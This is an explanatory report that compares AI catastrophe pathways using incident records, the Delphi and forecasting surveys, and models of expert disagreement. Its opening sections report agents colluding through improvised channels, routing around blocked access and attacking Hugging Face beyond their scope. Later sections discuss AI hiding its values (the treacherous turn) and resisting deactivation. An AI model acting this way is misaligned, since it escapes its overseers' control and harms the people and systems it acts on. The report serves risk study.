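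### Whether visible failures reduce later risk

An incident can lower the risk it reveals if people respond to it. Suppose two pathways each start with a 10% chance of catastrophe and produce three warnings, and each warning that people notice leads to a response that halves the remaining risk. If people have a 90% chance of noticing each warning on the first pathway and a 10% chance on the second, the risk falls to an average of 1.7% on the first and 8.6% on the second. The pathway with more recorded incidents would then have the lower remaining risk.

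In response to the breach, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved, cut its research systems off from most outside networks, and extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning. Staff are now expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

Its response to the earlier warnings is less encouraging. On 5 and 6 July, engineers blocked the route that agents had used, but by 8 July the agents had another. The engineers had fixed a security flaw, but the leaders of the incident response hadn't realized that agents were cooperating. By the calculation above, that warning would have removed almost none of the risk.

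A small failure can warn staff of a problem and still make a larger one more likely. According to OpenAI, the agents that set up the July message board had been trained during the May incidents, while the earlier board was running. Agents in training had learned to improvise such channels, and training had then reinforced the habit. OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea more obvious to the July agents.

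How much people learn from a failure also depends on who investigates it. The Decoder describes METR's proposal for independent inquiries that would trace misconduct to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies address the cause. These inquiries could take weeks or months, and companies would have to agree to them. Wijk and colleagues say they were aware while writing their report that harsh treatment might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their findings. If such reports deter companies from being open, recorded incidents could fall even though actual incidents do not.

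## Surveys and forecasts that compare AI risks

Incident records help little in judging pathways that leave few traces, so researchers also ask experts what they expect. The best-known answers are single estimates of the chance of disaster. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the extremes. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, also a computer scientist, thinks it is effectively zero. In a large survey by AI Impacts, roughly 40% of machine-learning researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%.

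These numbers can't be used to rank pathways, because they aren't broken down by pathway. If two people both answer 10%, one may be thinking almost entirely of misaligned takeover and the other of engineered pandemics. Field complains of a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible. A few surveys do cover dangers separately, but their results differ widely, partly because their questions are so different.

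### Safety researchers in 2020

In August 2020, a small team sent a questionnaire to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, most of them at leading organisations in the field, and 75 replied. The team asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. Respondents could also give a probability to "other scenarios".

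Three of the five scenarios involved misaligned AI. One was a single hostile system that quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the other two came from the two parts of Christiano's essay. The remaining scenarios were a war that AI made possible and deliberate misuse. The definitions kept the scenarios from overlapping. For example, Part I of Christiano's essay, the slow loss of control, counted only if neither of the other misalignment scenarios occurred, so anyone who expected a slow loss of control to end in a takeover had to give Part I a low share.

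The median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Few panel members considered the scenarios about equally likely, despite the similar medians. Almost two thirds gave at least three scenarios a probability of 10% or less, and each scenario received 70% or more from at least one member.

Suppose five researchers each assign a 60% probability to a different one of five scenarios and 10% to each of the other four. Every scenario then has a median probability of 10%, although each researcher strongly favours one of them.

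Medians also can't be added. The medians for the three misalignment scenarios sum to at most 37.5%, but when the organisers added up each person's answers, the median total was 50%. A typical response therefore gave misaligned AI half the probability, although splitting it into three scenarios had made each one look no more important than war or misuse.

Most respondents had little confidence in their answers. Their median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the probabilities for a fair die). The large share for "other" suggests that the list of scenarios was incomplete, and most of the extra scenarios respondents described had no public write-up. Some of that share may come from a loose definition. In the discussion *Is one question combining the risk of “too much” AI use*, one of the organisers accepted that the instructions should have made clear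 that using AI too little could also count as a catastrophe. A respondent who feared that humanity would ban AI and stagnate could only have put this under "other".

The organisers also found that 69% of respondents had become less worried about a sudden hostile superintelligence since entering the field. Some may have come to expect another catastrophe to happen first, as in the competing-risks examples above.

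The numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because they predate ChatGPT and the list had no separate item for AI-enabled coups or unreliable alignment work. Nobody seems to have published comparable conditional shares from safety researchers since.

### Twenty-four risks and 272 experts

A much larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), came from researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their minds. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

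The 24 risks came from a catalogue that condenses 1,725 risks from earlier frameworks. For each risk in their own field, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show what they expected by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm to a whole civilisation, such as a total surveillance state.

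The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, plus misalignment, which ranked lower.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
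|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |
| Misalignment | below 3.44 | about 17% | 9% |

Only 0.05 of a point separates the first risk from the fifth, so the order within the top five means very little. The 95% range for the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities is 16.9% to 26.4%, which overlaps with the range for every other risk in the top five.

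False information ranks above misalignment on mean severity, even though experts thought misalignment more likely to be catastrophic. This can happen because the mean treats each step on the severity scale as equal. Suppose one risk is certain to cause severe harm (level 4), and another is equally likely to cause substantial harm (level 3) or catastrophe (level 5). Both have a mean severity of 4. But if levels 3, 4 and 5 stand for 50, 10,000 and 10 million deaths, the first risk has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths and the second about 5 million. The chances of catastrophe are therefore more useful than the severity scores for ranking the pathways by expected harm.

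Experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one by 2030 would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way. They didn't ask the experts for a combined probability, and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

The risks also overlap. If AI helps somebody make a biological weapon, the result could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues define dangerous capabilities, the highest-ranked risk in the study, to include harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and accidents, so it covers parts of several pathways. A reader can't tell from its 21.5% whether the experts were more afraid of misuse or of takeover.

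Gradual disempowerment has the opposite problem, because MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* divides it among several risks. These include the loss of human agency, defined partly as people handing key decisions to AI, as well as power centralisation, inequality and unemployment, and the devaluation of human effort. An expert who accepted Kulveit and colleagues' whole argument would have had to split that view across all of these. Unreliable alignment work has no category of its own in the study.

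### Safeguards, expertise and what worries people most

Comparing the two scenarios gives a rough idea of which risks experts think people can reduce. The figure for competitive dynamics had the largest proportional drop, from 16.6% to 7%. Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

Competition looks surprisingly easy to reduce, given that Saeri and colleagues themselves describe it as a collective-action problem in which any developer that slows down bears the disadvantage alone. The scenario may remove much of that difficulty by assuming that governments and companies all make sensible efforts to reduce the risks. If they do, they have already overcome a large part of what makes a race dangerous.

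The falls in estimated risk don't measure marginal risk reduction, because nobody specified how much effort the safeguards would take. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short on purpose and acknowledge that experts may have imagined quite different policies. A risk that starts at 21% also has more room to fall than one that starts at 10%.

The order changed again when all the experts could choose from the whole list. They picked the three risks that most concerned them over the next five years, and 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% power centralisation, and 22.1% disinformation and influence. The loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities followed with 21.6% each. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%, so there was some agreement but no consensus. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern but only 20th by severity.

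Part of the difference probably comes from the wording of the question, which was about risks "causing harm" and didn't mention catastrophe, so an expert could reasonably choose a common danger over a rare one. The other difference is that experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about. As few as 34 people rated environmental harm, compared with 163 for lack of transparency.

Letting specialists judge their own fields makes sense when a question is technical. But people often enter a field because they think its problems are serious, so each risk may have been rated by those most worried about it. This could raise all the numbers, and it could also distort the ranking if, say, specialists in biological weapons overestimate the danger of those weapons by more than specialists in inequality overestimate the danger of inequality.

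Some experts also disagreed about whether misalignment was possible at all. One wrote that AI tools weren't yet advanced enough to create their own goals. Another expected harm only from the human values that a model absorbs. They answered in late 2025, months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack might not change the second expert's mind, because training had rewarded the agents for getting around limits, but it somewhat weakens the case for ruling out misalignment in the near term.

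### Forecasts from experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the ninth survey of the institute's panel, which includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). The survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

One question was about the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put it at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and the median member of the public at 35%. If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters thought there was a one-in-four chance of it coming by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives an overall chance of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

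Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, with transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon further down. The institute's summary gives this order without percentages, so it doesn't show how large the gaps are.

The high ranking of infrastructure errors is the most interesting result for comparing pathways. DeepMind's plan largely sets such mistakes aside. Both positions can be right, since a faulty power grid could easily kill 50 people without approaching the severe harms that DeepMind is planning for. The summary doesn't list misaligned AI as a separate cause, but misalignment could still cause some of the expected infrastructure failures or cyberattacks, as it arguably did in the Hugging Face breach.

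The institute also asked about a far larger catastrophe, in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The answers depended heavily on how fast AI was assumed to improve. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
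|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes the catastrophe five times as likely by both 2050 and 2100, and more than 12 times as likely by 2030. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before one killed 10% of humanity.

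### How much of the total risk comes from AI

In the forum discussion *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a reader raised the possibility that the Delphi experts might have given similar estimates if asked about catastrophe from any source, with or without AI. In that case, AI may not have increased the danger, but only become associated with risks that existed anyway. Saeri and colleagues asked only about AI, so their figures can't show whether this is true.

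The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to estimate the chance of a catastrophe killing 10% of humanity by 2100, both from any cause and from AI. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median estimates were 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

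AI's share of the total risk can rise because AI becomes more dangerous or because other things become less so. In the slow scenario, a 2% risk from AI and a 30% share imply a total risk of about 7%, which leaves roughly 5% for everything else. In the rapid scenario, a total risk of 15% minus 10% from AI also leaves 5%. Medians don't combine exactly, but these figures suggest that experts expected rapid progress to increase the danger from AI without doing much to reduce the danger from other sources.

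The share also depends on how large a role AI must play for a catastrophe to count. Respondents who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every kind of danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a low share thought that the other main dangers were serious enough without AI. If terrorists consult a chatbot while making a virus that they could have made without it, the first group might attribute the pandemic to AI and the second might not. The institute's summary describes these catastrophes as both "AI-related" and "directly caused by AI", which makes it harder to tell which ones count.

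The median expert in the survey gives a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the world's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. This is the closest the survey comes to a forecast of AI-enabled seizures of power, but a country could also become authoritarian gradually, or for reasons unrelated to AI.

None of these medians represents a settled view. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a report on the panel's earlier surveys, found that roughly half the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Even if the experts agreed with one another, their forecasts would therefore still cover a wide range of outcomes.

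Small differences in wording can also cause errors. According to the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after a reader pointed out an error involving a "metaprediction", a question that asks people to predict other people's answers. A prediction about the panel's answers can't be used as a prediction about AI, because someone who thinks fast progress is likely might still predict that most of the panel will say otherwise.

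### Why the levels differ so much

The Delphi experts and the forecasting panel seem to live in different worlds.

| Question | What counts | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities alone (Saeri and colleagues) | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or an intangible harm of similar rank | 2030 | 21.5% |
| Any AI-driven harm event (Forecasting Research Institute) | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2031 | About 16% (calculated) |
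| AI-related global catastrophe (Forecasting Research Institute) | Over 10% of humanity dead within five years | 2030 | 0.08% to 1% |

Different thresholds partly explain the gap between the first and third rows. The third row's threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, or more than 800 million people, which is about 800 times the Delphi study's death threshold. But thresholds can't explain why the first row is higher than the second. A single disaster that killed a million people or cost over $100 billion would easily qualify as a harm event in the second row, so the first row should be lower, especially since it covers only one of 24 risks.

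Intangible harms are the most likely explanation. MIT FutureTech, which ran the Delphi study, told experts to use the highest severity level if several types of harm were possible. Suppose an expert sees a 2% chance that dangerous capabilities kill a million people, a separate 5% chance that they cost over $100 billion, and a separate 14% chance that they cause a global loss of privacy. The expert would report a 21% chance of catastrophe, of which only 2 points involve mass death.

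Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) shows how easily readers can misread a forecast that combines several types of harm. Its first sentence puts the odds at one in five that, within five years, AI will acquire dangerous skills with weapons or do enough damage to kill millions of people. The full definition appears further down, so a reader who stopped at the first paragraph would badly misunderstand the figure. Nobody knows how much of the 21.5% refers to deaths, because the experts gave one answer for all the types of harm together.

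The scale also puts very unequal harms on the same level, such as a $100 billion loss and a worldwide loss of democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year.

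Financial losses can also build up without a single large event. Even if AI progress is slow, the forecasting panel expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028. If losses don't fall in the years between, the total will pass $100 billion by 2029. Only part of this would be due to AI, but a Delphi expert might reasonably count losses that build up over five years, while a forecaster judging an "event" probably wouldn't.

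The two groups also summarised their answers differently, with Saeri and colleagues reporting means and the Forecasting Research Institute reporting medians. If nine experts answer 2% and a tenth answers 80%, the median is 2% but the mean is 9.8%. The Delphi experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, so a few very worried experts could raise the mean considerably.

The estimates also differ in what they assume governments will do. Under business as usual, Delphi experts had to assume that nobody adds new safeguards. The forecasters could take likely responses into account, and their median expert and median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. But this can't fully explain the gap either, because Delphi experts still gave dangerous capabilities a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe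 when they assumed pragmatic mitigations.

Finally, the panels contain different people. The Delphi participants specialise in AI risk, and some nominated themselves. In an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament, domain experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6%, while superforecasters put it at 1%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Specialists seem to expect more extreme outcomes, but superforecasters considered the smaller AI harm event more likely than the experts did.

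No one has measured how much each of these differences contributes. The definition of harm probably matters most, since it is the only one that makes a loss of privacy equal to a million deaths. The institute's figures are more useful for estimating the chance of mass death from AI. The Delphi study is better for harms that can't be counted in deaths or dollars, though its catastrophes also include harms that can.

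### Why the order differs

Weapons are near the top of the Delphi ranking, but the forecasters put deliberate weaponisation fairly low. Much of this difference comes from how the two studies group risks. Saeri and colleagues combine weapons with cyberattacks, while the Forecasting Research Institute lists them separately and finds cyberattacks among the most commonly expected causes. Both panels therefore take misuse seriously, though they may have had hacking in mind more than biological weapons.

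Infrastructure errors lead the forecasters' list partly because the threshold is only 50 deaths. A threshold of a million would exclude most accidents at a hospital or power station.

Competition and power centralisation appear in the Delphi top five but not among the forecasters' causes, which doesn't mean the forecasters dismiss them. If a company rushes an unsafe system into a power grid because a rival is about to release one, and people die, a list of immediate causes will include the infrastructure failure but not the race that led to it. A government that slowly takes control of the press and the courts may never cause an event with 50 deaths, so power centralisation could be missing from the list too.

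A government deciding which emergency to prepare for should give more weight to the forecasters' order, because it describes the events that emergency services would have to handle. Someone designing competition policy would learn more from the Delphi study. Neither order settles whether takeover by misaligned AI is more important than gradual disempowerment, because neither survey's questions allow those two outcomes to be compared.

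### What researchers mention without a list

A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?", so that a list of risks would not influence what they thought about. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes sorting the answers by hand because automated methods worked less well.

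The most common concerns in the 3,718 responses were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Fewer responses mentioned concentration of power (3.9%), existential risk (3.4%) or disempowerment (1.0%). Karanam concludes that AI researchers worry mostly about immediate social problems and that the media gives extinction too much attention.

Karanam's survey is good evidence of what comes to researchers' minds first, but it doesn't show how likely they think extinction is. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction in 2060 and a 90% chance of mass unemployment in 2030 might well write about jobs. Most people also give only one or two answers when asked what worries them most. The AI Impacts survey asked for a probability, so a researcher could be counted in its 40% but not in Karanam's 3.4%.

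The ranking also depends on how the team divided the answers. Alignment and control made up 4.0% of responses, and advanced AI made up 2.0%. Adding these to disempowerment and existential risk gives about 10%, close to the figure for malicious use. The true total may be lower because some answers mentioned more than one topic. Even so, a single category for worries about losing control of AI would have been near the top of the table.

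The two largest categories are also hard to tell apart. Karanam's team defined malicious use as intentional harm and misuse as incorrect or inappropriate use, but their example of misuse is a researcher who fears that a powerful tool could be "misused in the wrong hands", which sounds intentional. Karanam notes that few respondents described a specific use or said who would be responsible. An answer of "misuse" might therefore refer to a student using AI to write an essay, which doesn't belong in a ranking of catastrophes, rather than a terrorist using it to make a virus.

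### Whether experts know the arguments

Experts may also rank a pathway low because they have never heard the case for it. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 replies. The questions covered their beliefs about AI and how well they knew technical terms such as "instrumental convergence", the premise that money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal.

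In the paper's table, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This doesn't match the abstract, which reports that only 21% had heard of it. By either figure, most of these experts didn't know one of the main reasons for expecting a capable AI to resist control.

Field found that beliefs tended to cluster into two views. One group regards AI as a controllable tool, tends to think catastrophic risks are overstated, and believes someone can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. The other group expects advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Respondents least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

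This doesn't show that learning the arguments makes people worry more. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and those who read a little and find it unconvincing may stop before they learn the field's vocabulary. Some of the terms belong to one intellectual community, so knowing them may reflect a person's social circle more than their understanding. The sample is also small, and only about 10 respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

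If unfamiliarity does lower people's estimates, it probably affects some pathways more than others. Anyone can picture a criminal using AI to hack a bank, but the arguments for scheming or gradual disempowerment take longer to explain. People who don't know those arguments would then rank misuse higher, while safety researchers might rank takeover higher because they have spent years thinking about it. We can't tell from either group's ranking which effect is larger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people with opposing views to study such disagreements more directly.

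## Methods for finding why experts rank the risks differently

Two experts may rank different pathways first for many reasons. One might count a permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe while the other counts only deaths, or they might agree about every danger but disagree about whether safety research works. Survey answers rarely show the reason. Researchers have developed several methods for finding the sources of such disagreements, but they have mostly applied them to the total risk from AI rather than to separate pathways.

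### Four kinds of disagreement

Experts can rank risks differently because they disagree about definitions, facts, values or what people can change. Larsen and his critics disagree about a definition, because they use "gradual disempowerment" for different events. Disagreements about facts are about how likely an event is, including claims about causes and the future. Disagreements about values are about how bad each outcome would be. Disagreements about what people can change are about how far extra effort would reduce a risk.

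Disagreements about facts, values and what people can change correspond to differences in the three numbers behind marginal risk reduction: a probability, a severity and the fraction of the risk that extra effort removes. To find which kind of disagreement explains their different rankings, two experts can first agree on which events they mean, since otherwise their probabilities describe different things. One of them then replaces their own numbers with the other's, one kind at a time, and checks whether the ranking changes.

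Suppose Ana gives takeover a probability of 10% and a severity of 1, and thinks extra effort would remove 2% of the risk. Her figures for misuse are 20%, 0.05 and 10%. Multiplying each set of figures gives 0.002 for takeover and 0.001 for misuse, so she ranks takeover first. Luis's figures are 8%, 1 and 1% for takeover, and 20%, 0.06 and 15% for misuse, so he ranks misuse first.

| Luis's ranking (invented figures) | Takeover | Misuse | Ranks first |
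|---|---|---|---|
| With his own figures | 0.0008 | 0.0018 | Misuse |
| With Ana's probabilities | 0.0010 | 0.0018 | Misuse |
| With Ana's severities | 0.0008 | 0.0015 | Misuse |
| With Ana's fractions | 0.0016 | 0.0012 | Takeover |

Ana and Luis might argue about the chance of takeover, but Luis would still rank misuse first even if he accepted both Ana's probabilities and her severities. Their rankings differ because they disagree about how much extra effort can achieve. In some other disputes, replacing any one of an expert's estimates with the other expert's doesn't change the ranking, but replacing two together does, so the disagreement has two sources.

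### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, applied a related test to recorded arguments. They used several language models to split guests' arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises and conclusions. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, often from people who had never debated each other, and looked for premises that contradicted one another. The latest version of the paper covers episodes up to March 2026.

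Koçak and colleagues call a contradiction between two experts "derivative" if it would disappear once they settled another one, and a "root" if it wouldn't. For example, LeCun thinks AI catastrophes are manageable, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. One root of their disagreement is whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Settling that question would remove four other contradictions. Another root is whether many well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable.

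In the arguments about existential risk, causal claims made up 40% of root disagreements but only 29% of premises. Forecasts made up 26% of root disagreements and 11% of premises. Claims about current facts were the most common type of premise, at 39%, but made up only 19% of root disagreements. Values were also less common among root disagreements (11%) than among premises (17%).

The guests disagreed mainly about how AI will develop and what it will cause, which is fairly encouraging because evidence can bear on both. Research and critical tests can narrow disagreements about causes, and people can update forecasts as events unfold. People who define a term differently need to translate between their definitions, and people with different values may have to bargain.

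Values probably matter more in a ranking of pathways than these figures suggest. Optimists and pessimists about extinction can agree that it would be terrible, but ranking pathways means comparing unlike outcomes, such as a billion deaths and a comfortable but permanent loss of human influence. Reasonable people may disagree about which is worse. Koçak and colleagues found a hint of this in arguments about AI and human relationships, where speakers disagreed about whether an artificial companion could provide real connection. Values made up 33% of the disagreements and 26% of the premises, but the sample was small enough that the difference could be chance.

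The method also relies on language models to fill in what speakers left unsaid. Speakers left value premises implicit more often than any other type, in 42.5% of cases. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked, so the models probably didn't invent much. But a speaker's stated reasons may not be the ones that convinced them.

### Maps of key hypotheses

A researcher can use a map of hypotheses to find a root disagreement before a debate starts. In 2019, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah diagrammed the hypotheses that divided alignment researchers. One box covers whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent with its own goals, and others cover whether AI capabilities will jump suddenly. Arrows connect these questions to the dangers and research plans that each answer supports.

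For example, someone who expects a sudden jump has less reason to think people can correct failures as they go, and more reason to want something close to proof that a system is safe. The arrows represent evidence rather than strict implication, so a person can accept a sudden jump and still reject the plan it supports. Learning this would be useful because it would show that the disagreement lies elsewhere. Cottier and Shah left out premises that most safety researchers already accepted, which keeps the diagram readable but makes it less helpful in disputes with outsiders.

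*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) built on the diagram with a software model that accepts probabilities. The model starts with people's general beliefs about AI and the analogies they use, such as the comparison with human evolution. It then covers the routes to highly capable AI, how quickly AI might improve, whether training could produce systems that pursue their own objectives, the effects of safety research, and the ways people might lose control of AI.

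Two researchers could enter their own numbers in such a model and look for the difference that changes the result most. But both projects concentrate on loss of control, so neither could fully explain why one person fears terrorists more than misaligned AI. A map for ranking pathways would also need to include how many people want to cause mass death and how well institutions resist a coup. It would be especially useful to include questions that affect several pathways, such as how quickly AI will improve, because the same answer can move some pathways up the ranking and others down.

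### A model of one dispute

In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) quantified a dispute between Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher. They compared the two men's views using ASI-PATH, the fault tree for takeover by a superintelligence, and found that they disagree about three of the tree's six conditions.

Bostrom and Goertzel differ on whether people would notice that an AI had the wrong values in time to contain it. Bostrom's treacherous turn depends on an AI being able to hide its values while it is weak. Goertzel expects such an AI to reveal them before it learns to deceive anyone, because sustained deception would be too complicated for it. Baum and colleagues call this the "sordid stumble". The Hugging Face breach fits Goertzel's view fairly well, since the agents wrote down that the attack was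 out of scope and unethical, although a more capable system might not leave such a record.

They also disagree about how hard it is to give an AI values that people would want. Bostrom thinks it is much easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand than one with human values. Goertzel, drawing on an argument by the researcher Kaj Sotala, accepts that human values are harder to learn than most concepts but doesn't think the difference is extraordinary.

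Their remaining dispute is whether an AI that starts with bad values might acquire better ones. Bostrom expects it to protect its current goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still has them. Goertzel suggests that almost all superintelligent minds may converge on the same abstract values, such as joy and growth. He admits that these values could still permit things people would find abhorrent.

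Baum and colleagues turned each position into a probability and then decided how much weight to give it.

| Condition for catastrophe | Probability if Bostrom is right | Probability if Goertzel is right | Weight on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| The AI fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.9 |

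If the other three conditions are treated as certain, multiplying each column gives a 51% chance of catastrophe on Bostrom's views and 10% on Goertzel's. The weights in the last column give 25%, and equal weights give 26%. Varying the three disputed numbers therefore changes the risk by a factor of about five.

Replacing Goertzel's views with Bostrom's one at a time shows which disagreement matters most. Goertzel's 10% risk rises to 12% with only Bostrom's view of containment, to 19% with only his view of whether an AI corrects its own goals, and to 22.5% with only his view of how hard it is to instil safe goals. The last question would therefore be the most useful one for them to settle, although the treacherous turn is the more famous idea.

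Baum and colleagues guessed the probabilities from what each position implies, without figures from Bostrom or Goertzel. They say they made the estimates with little effort and that some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. They also doubt that anyone is certain to build an AI that can start improving itself. If the chance of that were only 10%, both results would fall in proportion, to about 5% and 1%, and one would still be five times the other. The comparison is therefore more trustworthy than either result, though it too depends on the guesses in the table.

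The same model can show how a disagreement about facts leads to a disagreement about what to do. Bostrom has favoured strong isolation, even suggesting that scientists on a single international project should be cut off from the outside world. Goertzel thinks an AI is safer if it interacts with many people. Baum and colleagues explain that isolation makes containment more likely to succeed but may give the AI fewer chances to learn human values.

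Suppose isolation lowers the chance of failed containment by 10 percentage points and cuts the chance that people give the AI safe goals by a third. The risk then falls from 51% to 44% on Bostrom's numbers but rises from 10% to 12% on Goertzel's. Goertzel thinks teaching an AI good values is likely to work, so cutting that chance by a third does more harm. Each man would be right to recommend what he does, given his other beliefs. Their dispute over isolation comes from those beliefs, so arguing about isolation directly would probably achieve little.

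### Bringing opponents together

Bostrom and Goertzel took no part in Baum and colleagues' model. In an adversarial collaboration, by contrast, opposing scientists design decisive tests together, as Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. Nobody can run a decisive test of whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, so experts who collaborate this way on AI risk need questions that can be answered sooner.

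In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were concerned about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism community suggested the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, the two groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

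The groups were also asked to look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change what they believed. The institute measured a crux by how far a participant expects the answer to move their own forecast, and by how much the answer should narrow the gap between two participants' forecasts.

For example, a concerned participant who starts with a 25% estimate of catastrophe might say there is a 20% chance of some development by 2030. If it happens, their estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. If the person's beliefs are consistent, the average of the two, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must be 25%. A development that would leave the estimate at 25% either way would be useless as a crux, though it might be very important for other reasons.

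The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether ARC Evals, now called METR, would find before 2030 that AI systems had a set of dangerous abilities to act on their own. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%.

Even this question was hard to define precisely. One criterion was that the systems could avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. A reader of the study asked whether this meant renting computers from several cloud providers and making spare copies, or breaking into secure private data centres, which would be far harder. If the two sides read the criterion differently, they could still disagree about the answer in 2030.

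The discussions changed few minds. The median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said one reason was that politicians and the public paid more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The arguments themselves may therefore have changed estimates even less than these medians indicate.

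### Why views moved so little

The Forecasting Research Institute found moderate evidence against the idea that participants disagreed because they had failed to engage or to understand one another. Participants had put in many hours and could summarise the other side's arguments well. Differences in short-term expectations didn't explain much of the disagreement either, since the cruxes were weak.

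Longer-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. The groups differed on how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These are mostly disagreements about facts, but they concern events that may be decades away.

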